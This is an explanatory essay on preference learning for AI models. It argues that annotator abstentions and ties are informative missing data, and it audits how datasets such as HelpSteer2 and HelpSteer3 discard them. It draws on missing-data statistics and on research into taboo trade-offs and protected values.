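# Annotator abstentions as informative missing data in preference learning

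## Comparisons, rewards and missing answers

Preference learning trains AI systems on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to score by rule, such as helpfulness or tact. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses from a language model, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. An annotator is a person, or an AI model used in place of one, who makes the comparisons. Annotators sometimes abstain, meaning that they look at a comparison and name no winner, for any reason. Most pipelines delete these abstentions, which is harmless only if abstaining is unrelated to what the annotator would have chosen.

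Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to charge for a plot that holds the family's ancestral burial ground. Reply A names a fair price, and reply B declines to name one. The annotator comparing them reads both and presses "skip".

The training data will probably not show that an annotator skipped a comparison. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the RLHF datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. A skipped comparison has no such label. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts two rating interfaces, a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which had no midpoint and so required every rating to favour one response. Most of that difference is lost before training, because almost everyone reduces the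 judgements to a chosen and a rejected response.

### How comparisons train a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked responses for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They also had instructions to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, so abstention was part of the procedure.

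From the pairs the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward margin, $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. Annotators split evenly at a margin of 0, prefer A about 73% of the time at a margin of 1, and prefer A about 88% of the time at a margin of 2.

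Training searches for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the loss by taking the Bradley-Terry probability of each observed choice and maximising the average of its logarithm. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ this comes to minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

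If the model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and the resulting correction to the rewards is much larger. A skipped comparison has no $y_c$, so it adds no term to the loss and contributes no correction to the rewards.

Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. This connection is useful because statisticians have studied logistic regression with missing outcomes for decades. Suppose that many annotators judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when the margin equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 70% for A gives a margin of about 0.85. A sufficiently flexible reward model reproduces the log-odds of the answers in its training set, so the margin for the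 burial ground depends on which annotators answered.

Only margins within a prompt ever enter the loss. Add some amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt, and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,A) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + c(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, states in a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A second lemma states that they also lead to the same optimal language model, given the usual penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. Developers therefore don't need the constant for training, and they set it by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

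The lost constant matters more for abstentions. Rewards of 3 and 2 for replies A and B fit the data as well as rewards of −40 and −41. An annotator who likes both replies and slightly prefers A gives the same label as one who finds both repugnant and A slightly less so. If an annotator skipped because they think nobody should weigh prices for a burial ground at all, differences between rewards cannot represent that objection, even if the pipeline keeps the skip.

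### Three kinds of missing answer

Three symbols are enough to state the problem. For each comparison that an annotator sees:

- $X$ is the set of features that the reward model takes as input, normally the prompt and the two responses.
- $Y$ is the would-be choice: 1 if the annotator would choose A, 0 if the annotator would choose B, whether or not the annotator actually answers.
- $R$ is 1 if the annotator answered and 0 if the annotator abstained.

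A complete log would hold $X$ and $R$ for every comparison, but $Y$ only where $R = 1$. For the burial ground comparison, $R = 0$ and $Y$ is blank.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. The modern threefold classification grew out of that paper, although its first category, "missing completely at random", came later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin did not mention this category and instead paired "missing at random" with a condition on the observed data.

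Answers are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of an answer does not depend on the data, so that $P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1)$. For example, a server fault might lose one comparison in fifty, regardless of content.

Answers are missing at random (MAR) when, given the observed features $X$, the chance of an answer does not depend on the choice $Y$ the annotator would have made: $P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$. Suppose annotators skip long pairs about tax law far more often than short pairs about recipes. The answers are still MAR if, for any given pair, annotators who would have chosen A skip as often as those who would have chosen B.

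Answers are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of an answer still depends on $Y$ after the analyst accounts for everything observed. The burial ground example could easily be MNAR. Annotators who lean towards reply B may do so because pricing the land offends them, and the same feeling may make them skip, while those who lean towards A see an ordinary valuation question and answer it.

Seaman and colleagues distinguish a weaker version of MAR, which concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, from a stronger one, which concerns every pattern that could have occurred. A batch in which nobody skipped trivially meets the weaker version, even if the annotators who favour B are the ones likely to skip in the next batch. The formulas above express the stronger version, which *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) identifies as relevant to consistency,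 meaning that estimates approach the truth as data accumulate.

### What deletion assumes

Statisticians call it complete-case analysis when someone drops the incomplete records and fits the model to the rest. A reward model fitted this way learns $P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1)$, the share choosing A among those who answered. The developer wanted $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the share among everyone who saw the comparison. Bayes' rule connects the two:

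$$P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1) = P(Y=1 \mid X)\cdot\frac{P(R=1 \mid X, Y=1)}{P(R=1 \mid X)}$$

They agree when the fraction on the right equals 1, which happens when annotators who would choose A answer at the same rate as everyone else who sees that pair. So deletion assumes that $R$ is independent of $Y$ given $X$, where $X$ means what the reward model conditions on. (It also assumes that somebody answers. A pair that everyone declines leaves no share to estimate.)

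Complete-case analysis is valid for most regression models if the chance of a complete record does not depend on the outcome once the model includes the right covariates. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, a guide for epidemiologists, because many people believe the method requires MCAR. *On the bias of complete‐ and shifting‐case meta‐regressions with missing covariates* gives a similar condition for regressions that pool the results of many studies. Annotators can therefore skip nine tax questions in ten without biasing the margins on tax questions, provided that the answers they give are typical of those they would have given to the questions they skipped.

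Logistic regression even tolerates some dependence on the outcome. Hughes and colleagues list several such exceptions. In the simplest, answering depends only on the outcome. For comparisons, this might mean that annotators about to pick the left-hand response skip more often, by the same factor for every prompt. An intercept would absorb that effect, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no intercept unless someone adds one. These exceptions probably don't help much with contested prompts, where skipping is likely to depend on outcome and content together. For example, people who would choose the reply that declines to name a price might skip when the prompt concerns a burial ground but answer when it concerns a used car. Complete-case estimates are generally biased in that situation. The exceptions also fail when a yes-or-no outcome is set by a threshold on a continuous quantity and answering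 depends on that quantity. A choice between two replies looks a lot like such an outcome, since it reflects a strength of preference, and annotators who skip close calls are reacting to that strength.

### Annotators whom the reward model cannot tell apart

The reward model does not condition on the annotator. Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS* that the standard objective pools everyone's comparisons into one likelihood and drops the index identifying who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this kind of omitted variable hidden context, meaning something that affects the labels but is not an input to the model.

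Hidden context can make deleting abstentions harmful even when no annotator's abstention depends on the answer they would have given. Suppose 100 annotators see the burial-ground comparison. Fifty belong to a community that holds such land sacred, and they abstain half the time, regardless of which reply they would have picked. The other fifty always answer.

| | Would choose A | Would choose B | Share who answer | Recorded for A | Recorded for B |
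|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the land sacred | 10 | 40 | 50% | 5 | 20 |
| Does not | 40 | 10 | 100% | 40 | 10 |
| All annotators | 50 | 50 | 75% | 45 | 30 |

Within each group the answers are missing at random, and a reward model with group among its inputs would learn the correct margin for each, about −1.39 and +1.39. The pooled model, which lacks that input, learns from 45 choices for A and 30 for B. This gives a margin of about 0.41 in favour of naming a price, although the 100 annotators were evenly split. In the epidemiologists' terms, group membership affects both the answer and the chance of answering, so omitting it from the regression biases the result. Hughes and colleagues give an example in which a mother's substance use predicts both her child's later mental health and whether the child's own cannabis use is recorded. The missing records bias the regression unless it includes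 the mother's substance use.

It is also unclear how far an evenly split pool should produce a margin of zero, because pooling already aggregates people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives across the whole mix of annotators. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The customer base skews the mix in that example, but abstention can also skew it after a developer has recruited a balanced pool, and counting the recruits will not reveal the skew. The theorem also assumes that the compared pairs are drawn uniformly at random from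 all possible pairs, which stops being true once annotators decline some kinds of pair more than others.

Recording each annotator's demographic group would help, but perhaps not by much. Raj studied 1,394 annotators in PRISM, a public dataset that unusually keeps a stable identifier for each person, and modeled how each one used the rating scale. Of six recorded characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had an association that survived correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's baseline scores. These figures concern scoring habits, not abstention, but they are a reason to doubt that adding a few demographic variables to the model would make abstentions missing at random (MAR).

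An auditor with the full log can refute MCAR, for instance by finding that skip rates differ between comparisons about burial grounds and comparisons about recipes. But the observed data cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR, as Hughes and colleagues stress. If 40 annotators choose A, 20 choose B and 40 skip, the skippers might have split two to one like the rest, or they might all have chosen B, which would turn a clear win for A into a 60–40 win for B. Recruiting more annotators would make those three percentages more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* explains that a method that assumes only MAR will converge on the value that MAR implies, whether or not MAR is true.

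Sadinle and Reiter (2016), in *Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data*, give a real example of how much estimates can depend on the assumption made about missing answers. They reanalysed a survey from the four weeks before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, in which people could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and treated "don't know" as missing. Their own assumption led to quite different estimates of attendance and support from two standard alternatives, and none of the three produced a joint range that contained the actual result. They do not use the result to choose among the assumptions, because support for independence was rising during the survey.

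Calling an answer "missing" assumes that it exists. In Slovenia it did, in the sense that everyone who had said "don't know" later voted or stayed at home. But a person who refuses to weigh prices for a burial ground may have no answer for any method to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even the answers annotators give often reflect no underlying preference.

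## Finding where abstentions are discarded

Skipped comparisons can be lost at several points between the labelling screen and the reward model, so it makes sense to audit the pipeline in order. The auditor first lists the response options annotators had, then the rules for skipping or flagging a task, then the filters developers applied after labelling. At each step the auditor counts the lost comparisons and checks which prompts they came from. The breakdown by prompt can reveal coverage loss, in which a kind of prompt disappears from the training data because annotators so often decline its comparisons.

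### Ties and "can't tell" in 2017

The practice of dropping abstentions goes back at least to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and pressed one of four keys: left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers stored a tie as a half-and-half label. For a reward margin $m$, such a label adds this loss:

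$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss on a tie is about 0.69 at a reward margin of 0 and 1.13 at a margin of 2, so training on a tie moves the two rewards closer together. Christiano and colleagues considered ties quite informative as long as they were not too common, but left "can't tell" comparisons out of the database.

Their instructions show that "can't tell" responses depended on what the clips showed. For a task in which a robot balances a pendulum, they told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. Discarding these "can't tells" probably did little harm, because contractors could still prefer a clip with an upright pendulum to one with no pendulum in view, and an obstructed view has nothing to do with anyone's values. The Atari instructions also asked contractors to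 minimise "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. An auditor should read such instructions alongside the counts, because a low abstention rate may only mean that the instructions discouraged abstaining.

### Options, skips and flags in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in enough detail to trace most of the lost data. Annotators had seven options. Six rated one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, on a scale from −3 to 3. The scale had no zero for "equally good" because the team wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. The seventh option, "neither response is valid", was coded −100, and the guidelines reserved it for egregious failures.

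The guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so a tie went into the data as a slight preference for brevity. The form required annotators to pick a winner, but some wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal. The team excluded the 7.6% of justifications that stated no preference, including these. An audit therefore has to look for abstentions recorded as choices as well as deleted ones.

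The skip rules appear in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the parent dataset, whose ratings came from the same annotation effort. Annotators could flag a task as invalid and skip it on four grounds: personal data, a language other than English, a need for coding skills, and questions about the assistant itself. None of these covers an annotator who understands the question about the burial ground but objects to putting a price on it. That annotator would have to skip without a matching reason, misuse a flag, or choose one response as better.

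Filtering can also remove everything an annotator submitted. The vendor, Scale AI, removed annotations from people it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Across all stages, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Removing people for low agreement probably removes a lot of careless work, but it could also remove careful annotators in the minority, along with all their answers, whether about recipes or burial grounds.

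### What the filters removed

Wang and colleagues sent each task to three to five annotators. Fewer than 10% of tasks had fewer than three useful annotations, because annotators had skipped tasks they could not rate effectively or had voted "neither response is valid". This figure doesn't separate skips from rejections of both responses, or show which prompts received them.

The team then kept the three annotations closest to one another and rounded their average to the nearest integer. They cut 10% of tasks because the three scores spanned more than two points. They also cut the 22% whose rounded average was zero, reasoning that these preferences were too uncertain to train on. That left 7,118 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor dataset, lists 9,125 samples for the older one with the zeros left in, so the second cut removed 2,007.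 If those 9,125 are the 90% that passed the first cut, there were about 10,100 tasks before filtering, and 70% of them remained after both cuts.

Together, the two cuts let a pair into training only if all the retained annotators favoured the same response. If all three favour the same response, their scores lie between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1, so they are at most two points apart and their average can't round to zero. Such a pair passes both cuts. The first cut removes any split over which response is better if the scores are more than two points apart. The only remaining splits consist of votes of −1 and 1, such as [−1, −1, 1], and the second cut removes these because their average is a third of a point from zero and rounds to zero.

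The rule treats splits unevenly. The team always drops a task when three annotators split two to one. But when five annotators give scores of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, the team discards the two negative scores as outliers and counts the remaining three annotators as agreeing.

Removing pairs on which annotators disagree makes sense if the disagreement comes from carelessness. But annotators could also disagree about the burial ground because they hold different, definite views. A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs hides those disagreements and tends to exaggerate the reward margins.

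### Why filtering raises agreement

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. It compares how far apart two annotators' scores are on the same task with how far apart they would be by chance, given how often annotators use each score:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference on the same task}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues discarded outlying scores and tasks with wide disagreement, and to 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. They take the final figure to suggest good reliability. However, the filters select tasks by how close their scores are, so filtering lowers the measured disagreement, whatever caused it.

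To see how large this effect can be, suppose that three annotators press the six ranking buttons at random. Kappa starts at 0. Removing the tasks with a spread above two points raises it to about 0.83, and then removing the zeros raises it to about 0.86. Among the remaining tasks, the mean squared difference between two annotators is 4/3, compared with 28/3 by chance, which gives a kappa of $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$, close to the published figure.

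The raw kappa of 0.489 and the share of tasks that survived filtering show that the real data were much better than noise. Only 25% of random tasks would pass both cuts, against about 70% of the real ones. Choosing the closest three scores out of five, as the team did for some tasks, would let more noise through. An auditor should ask for the raw agreement and the survival rate, and should put little weight on the agreement after filtering.

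### Later datasets

HelpSteer3-Preference has over 40,000 samples and the same seven options, but it treats "neither response is valid" more strictly. In the 2024 dataset, such a vote removed only that annotation from the task. Wang and colleagues now remove the whole sample if even one annotator votes this way. One annotator can therefore discard the choices of four others, and recruiting more annotators per task makes this more likely.

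The list of flags also grew from four to about ten, and an annotator who selects any of them doesn't rate the task. The new flags cover requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and requests for unsafe content, including unethical activities, regardless of the user's intent. Because these rules depend on the prompt rather than the annotator's leaning, they need not bias the margins on the remaining prompts. However, they reduce coverage of subjects where people hold strong views.

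The burial-ground comparison could be discarded at four points. An annotator might flag it as a request for financial advice. If nobody does, one annotator who thinks both replies are unacceptable can remove it by voting "neither response is valid". If everyone picks a winner but the three closest scores are far apart, the team excludes the comparison, reasoning that the task was overly subjective or that annotators missed something important. If those three scores are mildly split, they average to zero and the comparison stays out of reward model training. It is used only if the three retained annotators lean the same way.

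The team did publish the samples with an average of zero, so anyone can count them by language or topic. In their own breakdown, preferences in the general, science and code subsets cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while those in the multilingual subset peak near zero, so dropping the zeros probably removes a larger share of the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, who came from a different vendor, may have had less training to give strong judgements, or that the prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Neither explanation has much to do with principled refusal, which is a reason not to read every concentration of missing data as a moral objection.

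Data can also be lost after a dataset is published. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward model trained partly on HelpSteer3 and adds a filter that discards any pair on which a large language model's preference contradicts the human label. This filter removes comparisons on which people agree with one another but not with the language model.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison and an option to record a tie. The method discards the ties. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that ties could be evidence of small differences in preference. An auditor who looked only at MultiPref would find the ties intact, so the training code needs checking too.

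The same paper gives a reason to keep disagreement. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four annotators as a signal of how strong each preference was, their reward model scored 3 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, than a standard Bradley-Terry model. This shows that using variation in agreement, which the HelpSteer filters largely remove, can improve a reward model, though the experiment did not test abstentions directly.

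Evaluation sets have similar filters. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three annotators labelled each comparison and could call it a tie, a label the benchmark keeps. But the team discarded 23% of the instances because the criteria for judging them were invalid and another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. If both training sets and benchmarks drop contested comparisons, a reward model can do badly on them without anyone noticing.

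### Counting the losses separately

In the broad sense of naming no winner, ties and flagged tasks are abstentions too. An audit needs to count them separately, because they carry different information. Take the two replies about the burial ground:

- An annotator who calls them equally good has finished the comparison. This is a tie, and a half-and-half label can represent it.
- If some annotators choose A and others choose B, nobody has abstained. This is disagreement, and the split itself is the data.
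- If the prompt contains the family's address, the task is invalid under a rule about personal data, and the flag says nothing about how anyone would compare the replies.
- An annotator who could have compared them under the rules but chose neither has abstained in the narrower sense that matters most here. The reason could be confusion, boredom, a low opinion of both replies or a refusal on principle.

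A zero average in HelpSteer always comes from disagreement, even though it looks like a tie, because annotators couldn't enter a zero. The −100 code is used both for abstentions and for low ratings of both responses, and a difference in rewards can't show that both were rated low.

Public preference datasets that list skipped comparisons with a reason for each are hard to find, but the vendor may still have at least some of this information. For example, HelpSteer3's annotators chose a named flag when they declared a task invalid, so the labelling system presumably recorded which one. An auditor should ask for the vendor's logs before trying to infer reasons from the published data.

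The table below is filled in for HelpSteer2-Preference as an example, including the rules it shares with its parent dataset. The last two columns are for the dataset under audit.

| Step | What to record | HelpSteer2-Preference | Number lost | Prompts most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt selection | Prompts removed before labelling, by topic and language | Non-English and code prompts | | |
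| Response options | Whether annotators could choose "tie", "can't tell" or "neither" | "Neither" only; ties go to the shorter response | | |
| Invalid tasks | Count for each flag | Four flags | | |
| Skips | Count for each reason | With "neither" votes, left under 10% of tasks short of three annotations | | |
| "Neither" votes | Votes, and tasks removed because of them | Votes excluded; count combined with skips | | |
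| Annotator removal | People removed, and why | Untrusted or consistently low agreement | | |
| Disagreement | Tasks cut, and raw agreement before the cut | 10% of tasks; raw kappa 0.489 | | |
| Ties and zero averages | True ties separately from averaged splits | 22%, all averaged splits | | |
| Later use | Filters in the training code and evaluation sets | Depends on the user | | |

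## Working out what an abstention means

Suppose a vendor's log shows that 30 of 100 annotators skipped the burial-ground comparison. How a developer should treat these skips depends on what the annotators would have chosen, which depends on why they skipped. Some may have had a clear favourite, others may have leaned so slightly that either answer would have been nearly arbitrary, and others may have had no choice to report.

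### Everyday reasons for skipping

Annotators may skip a comparison because the options are nearly equal. For example, two replies might give the same recipe for lentil soup and differ only in when the cumin goes in. An annotator who had to answer would pick each about half the time, and so has only a weak preference. The skip is still informative because it suggests that the reward margin is close to zero.

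An annotator who abstains because both options are bad may still strongly prefer one of them. Suppose a user asks for help with a eulogy, and both replies invent events in the dead man's life, but one also gets his name wrong. The annotator might skip the comparison because neither reply is fit to send, even though they could easily say which is worse. Recording the abstention as a tie would put the estimated preference margin near zero when the actual margin might be large.

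An annotator who skips a comparison to save effort also has a preference, or would have formed one after reading the responses. Someone near the end of a shift, for example, may skip a comparison between two 900-word responses about pension rules. How often this happens depends a lot on the task format. These missing labels are plausibly missing at random (MAR), since length is a feature of the responses and the time of day has little to do with which response is better.

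An annotator who abstains for lack of knowledge may have nothing to hide. Suppose two replies disagree about whether it is safe to combine two heart drugs, and the annotator has no medical training. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang for a useful test, which is whether the choice would still be difficult if the chooser knew everything relevant to it. Here it probably wouldn't. A pharmacist would have a definite answer, and the developer should want that answer rather than a guess based on which reply sounds more confident. Goodman adds that people can be ignorant about values, as when they can't choose between giving to Save the Children and to Greenpeace because they don't know which cause matters more. It is much less clear which expert should settle that question.

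Annotators may also abstain because a task distresses them. For example, an annotator who has survived an assault may close a task in which a user describes one. They may well have a view on which reply is more compassionate, and it may differ from the views of people without that experience, so these answers are likely to be missing not at random (MNAR).

Distress might also change the answers that annotators do give. According to a 2026 hypothesis, raters' preferences may shift under sustained stress. Annotators who work in the same conditions could shift the same way, so averaging their answers would not necessarily remove the effect. This is still only a hypothesis, though its proponents state five testable predictions and plan a pilot study. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only developers hold. If the hypothesis is right, the answers from a distressing batch are a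 poor guide to what the people who skipped it would have said when less distressed.

### Conflict between considerations

Suppose a user shares a poem written for a dying father and asks whether it is any good. One reply says plainly that the metre is clumsy, and the other is warm and barely mentions it. An annotator who cares about both honesty and kindness might read both replies carefully and still not be able to say which is better.

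The two replies might be equally good, or they might be incomparable in the broad sense that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Chang defends this second possibility with what she calls the small-improvement argument. In Goodman's account, someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet, but the person may still find neither tastier. In that case, the original desserts were not equally tasty. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since the person has tried both and is the authority on which tastes better to them. Chang calls such options "on a par" and reserves "incomparable" for options that cannot be compared at all.

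An auditor can apply this argument by improving the candid reply a little, perhaps by adding a suggestion for the last line, and showing the pair again. If the annotator now picks the candid reply, the originals were probably close to equal. If they still abstain, the replies may be on a par, but the annotator may also be ignoring small differences. For example, someone who abstains whenever the replies differ in value by less than 1 would abstain when the candid reply is 0.6 worse, and again when an improvement worth 1.2 makes it 0.6 better. Only an improvement worth at least twice the threshold would rule this explanation out.

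It matters which explanation is right, because a half-and-half label is suitable for a tie but not for parity. Call the candid reply A, its improved version A+ and the warm reply B. If the developer records both abstentions as ties, training tries to satisfy

$$r(A) = r(B), \qquad r(A^+) = r(B), \qquad r(A^+) > r(A)$$

and no set of rewards can do that. The two ties pull the rewards of A and A+ together, even though the annotator clearly prefers A+.

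Chang thinks people can still choose rationally between options on a par. When the reasons supplied by the options don't settle the choice, a person can commit to one feature, such as candour, and so create a new reason. An annotator who is forced to choose might do this. Their answer would be sincere, but it would record a preference they didn't have before they were asked.

### Refusal on principle

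Some annotators object to making the comparison at all. Psychologists have studied such comparisons as taboo trade-offs. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) defines these as explicit comparisons or transactions that violate deeply held intuitions about the integrity, or even sanctity, of certain relationships and the values that come from them.

Their theory starts from four models for organising relationships. In communal sharing, people hold things in common and don't keep accounts. Authority ranking puts people in order, equality matching balances turns and favours, and market pricing uses prices and other ratios. A trade-off becomes taboo when somebody uses the terms of one model to value something that belongs under another. People usually react worst when market pricing is applied to communal sharing, as when a mother offers to nurse her sick child for $30 an hour, payable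 with interest when the child turns 21. Cultures differ about which things belong under which model, so one annotator may read the question about the burial ground as an insult while another sees a routine valuation.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to trades that violate sacred values. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, which rules out trading it against ordinary goods. In their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food or house cleaning, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights for orphans. Outrage averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the taboo purchases and 2.68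 for the routine ones, but libertarians showed hardly any outrage at either. If abstentions follow a similar pattern, the skip rate on prompts about taboo trades will depend heavily on who the annotators are.

The second experiment reveals more about what goes on during a comparison. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, saving Johnny would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, saving him meant letting another sick boy die. The researchers also varied what Robert decided and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

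In the taboo version, participants felt little outrage at Robert if he quickly chose to save Johnny (1.51 out of 7), but more if he made the same choice after long thought (3.43). When the choice was between two children, long thought instead reduced average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. Participants seem to have taken deliberation as a sign of respect when both options were sacred, but as part of the offence when one was money.

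Annotators who feel this way about burial grounds might pick reply B without hesitation, because B is a refusal to name a price. They might balk if they also had to write a justification weighing the merits of both replies. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because participants judged somebody else's decision, and the researchers did not study whether people would decline to make such a decision themselves.

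Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, offer an explanation that comes closer to abstention. They propose that protected values, which people resist trading off against other values, particularly economic ones, come from rules about actions. People therefore care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. From this, Baron and Spranca predicted that protected values would be insensitive to quantity, apply especially to the holder's own conduct, and feel like moral obligations. They also expected people to get angry at the thought of a trade-off and to deny that it was necessary. Across five studies, all these properties tended to accompany resistance to trade-offs.

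An annotator might skip a pair, even knowing that someone else will label it, because they are following a rule about their own conduct. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe a similar attitude among people with protected values for forests, who say they should not buy stock in a company that destroys forests even if buying it would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour.

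Whether an abstention hides a choice depends on the pair, even when the annotator's reason for abstaining is the same. An annotator who objects to pricing the burial ground would very probably choose reply B over reply A if they had to answer, so their abstention hides a choice. But if the pair were A and a reply C that names a higher price, both replies would do what the annotator objects to, and the annotator might have no view about which is better. A forced answer would then measure something else, such as which reply was better written.

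### Goods that a price misrepresents

Fiske and Tetlock separate two explanations of why people resist comparing values. The cognitive explanation is that the comparison is unfamiliar or hard, and people have no experience or cultural standard to go by. The other, which they take from philosophers including Joseph Raz, is constitutive incommensurability, which means people believe that putting one value into a trade-off with another undermines that value. Raz wrote that it is "impoverishing to compare the value of a marriage with an increase in salary".

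The philosophical claim is that refusing to put a price on some goods is part of what it means to have them. Part of being a friend, for example, is not putting a price on the friendship. Someone who does so has misunderstood what friendship is or is no longer acting as a friend, and calculating the price more carefully wouldn't help. On this view, a descendant who works out a fair price for the burial ground is no longer treating it as the place where their ancestors lie.

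Constitutive incommensurability concerns the act of comparing, whereas Chang's parity is a possible result of it. A person can compare pie with sorbet without harm to either and conclude that they are on a par. An annotator who finds two replies on a par need not mind the question and can still commit to one of them. But an annotator who thinks that pricing the land degrades it objects to the question, and more time or better information may only make things worse.

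It also differs from giving the land infinite weight, although Tetlock and colleagues' definition of a sacred value covers both. Infinite weight would produce a definite choice whenever only one reply respected the land. It would also be awkward to aggregate because, as Baron and Leshner point out, if one person assigns a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever value everyone else assigns.

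### How firm the refusals are

A sceptic has good reasons to think that many refusals are postures, or rules that people have never thought through. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often go along with them once somebody reframes them as routine or tragic. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes one tactic that replaces talk of sacred values and money with bland terms like "costs and benefits" and "analysis", and another that stresses how dire and unavoidable the trade-off is.

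Baron and Leshner tested whether people would make exceptions to their protected values. In one experiment, 50 students judged 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and 57% of the time they said the action was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When an interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify these actions, they could think of some in about half the cases. In a later experiment, the researchers asked some participants to find counterexamples for half of the items. The share of those items that participants treated as absolute fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other items hardly changed.

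Participants also made exceptions for small risks. In an experiment about approving genetically engineered wheat, some said they would accept it only if it did no harm, or would not accept it even then. Yet they approved it in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. They might have been rounding that chance down to zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. The amount mattered too, even though people with protected values usually claim that it doesn't. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held".

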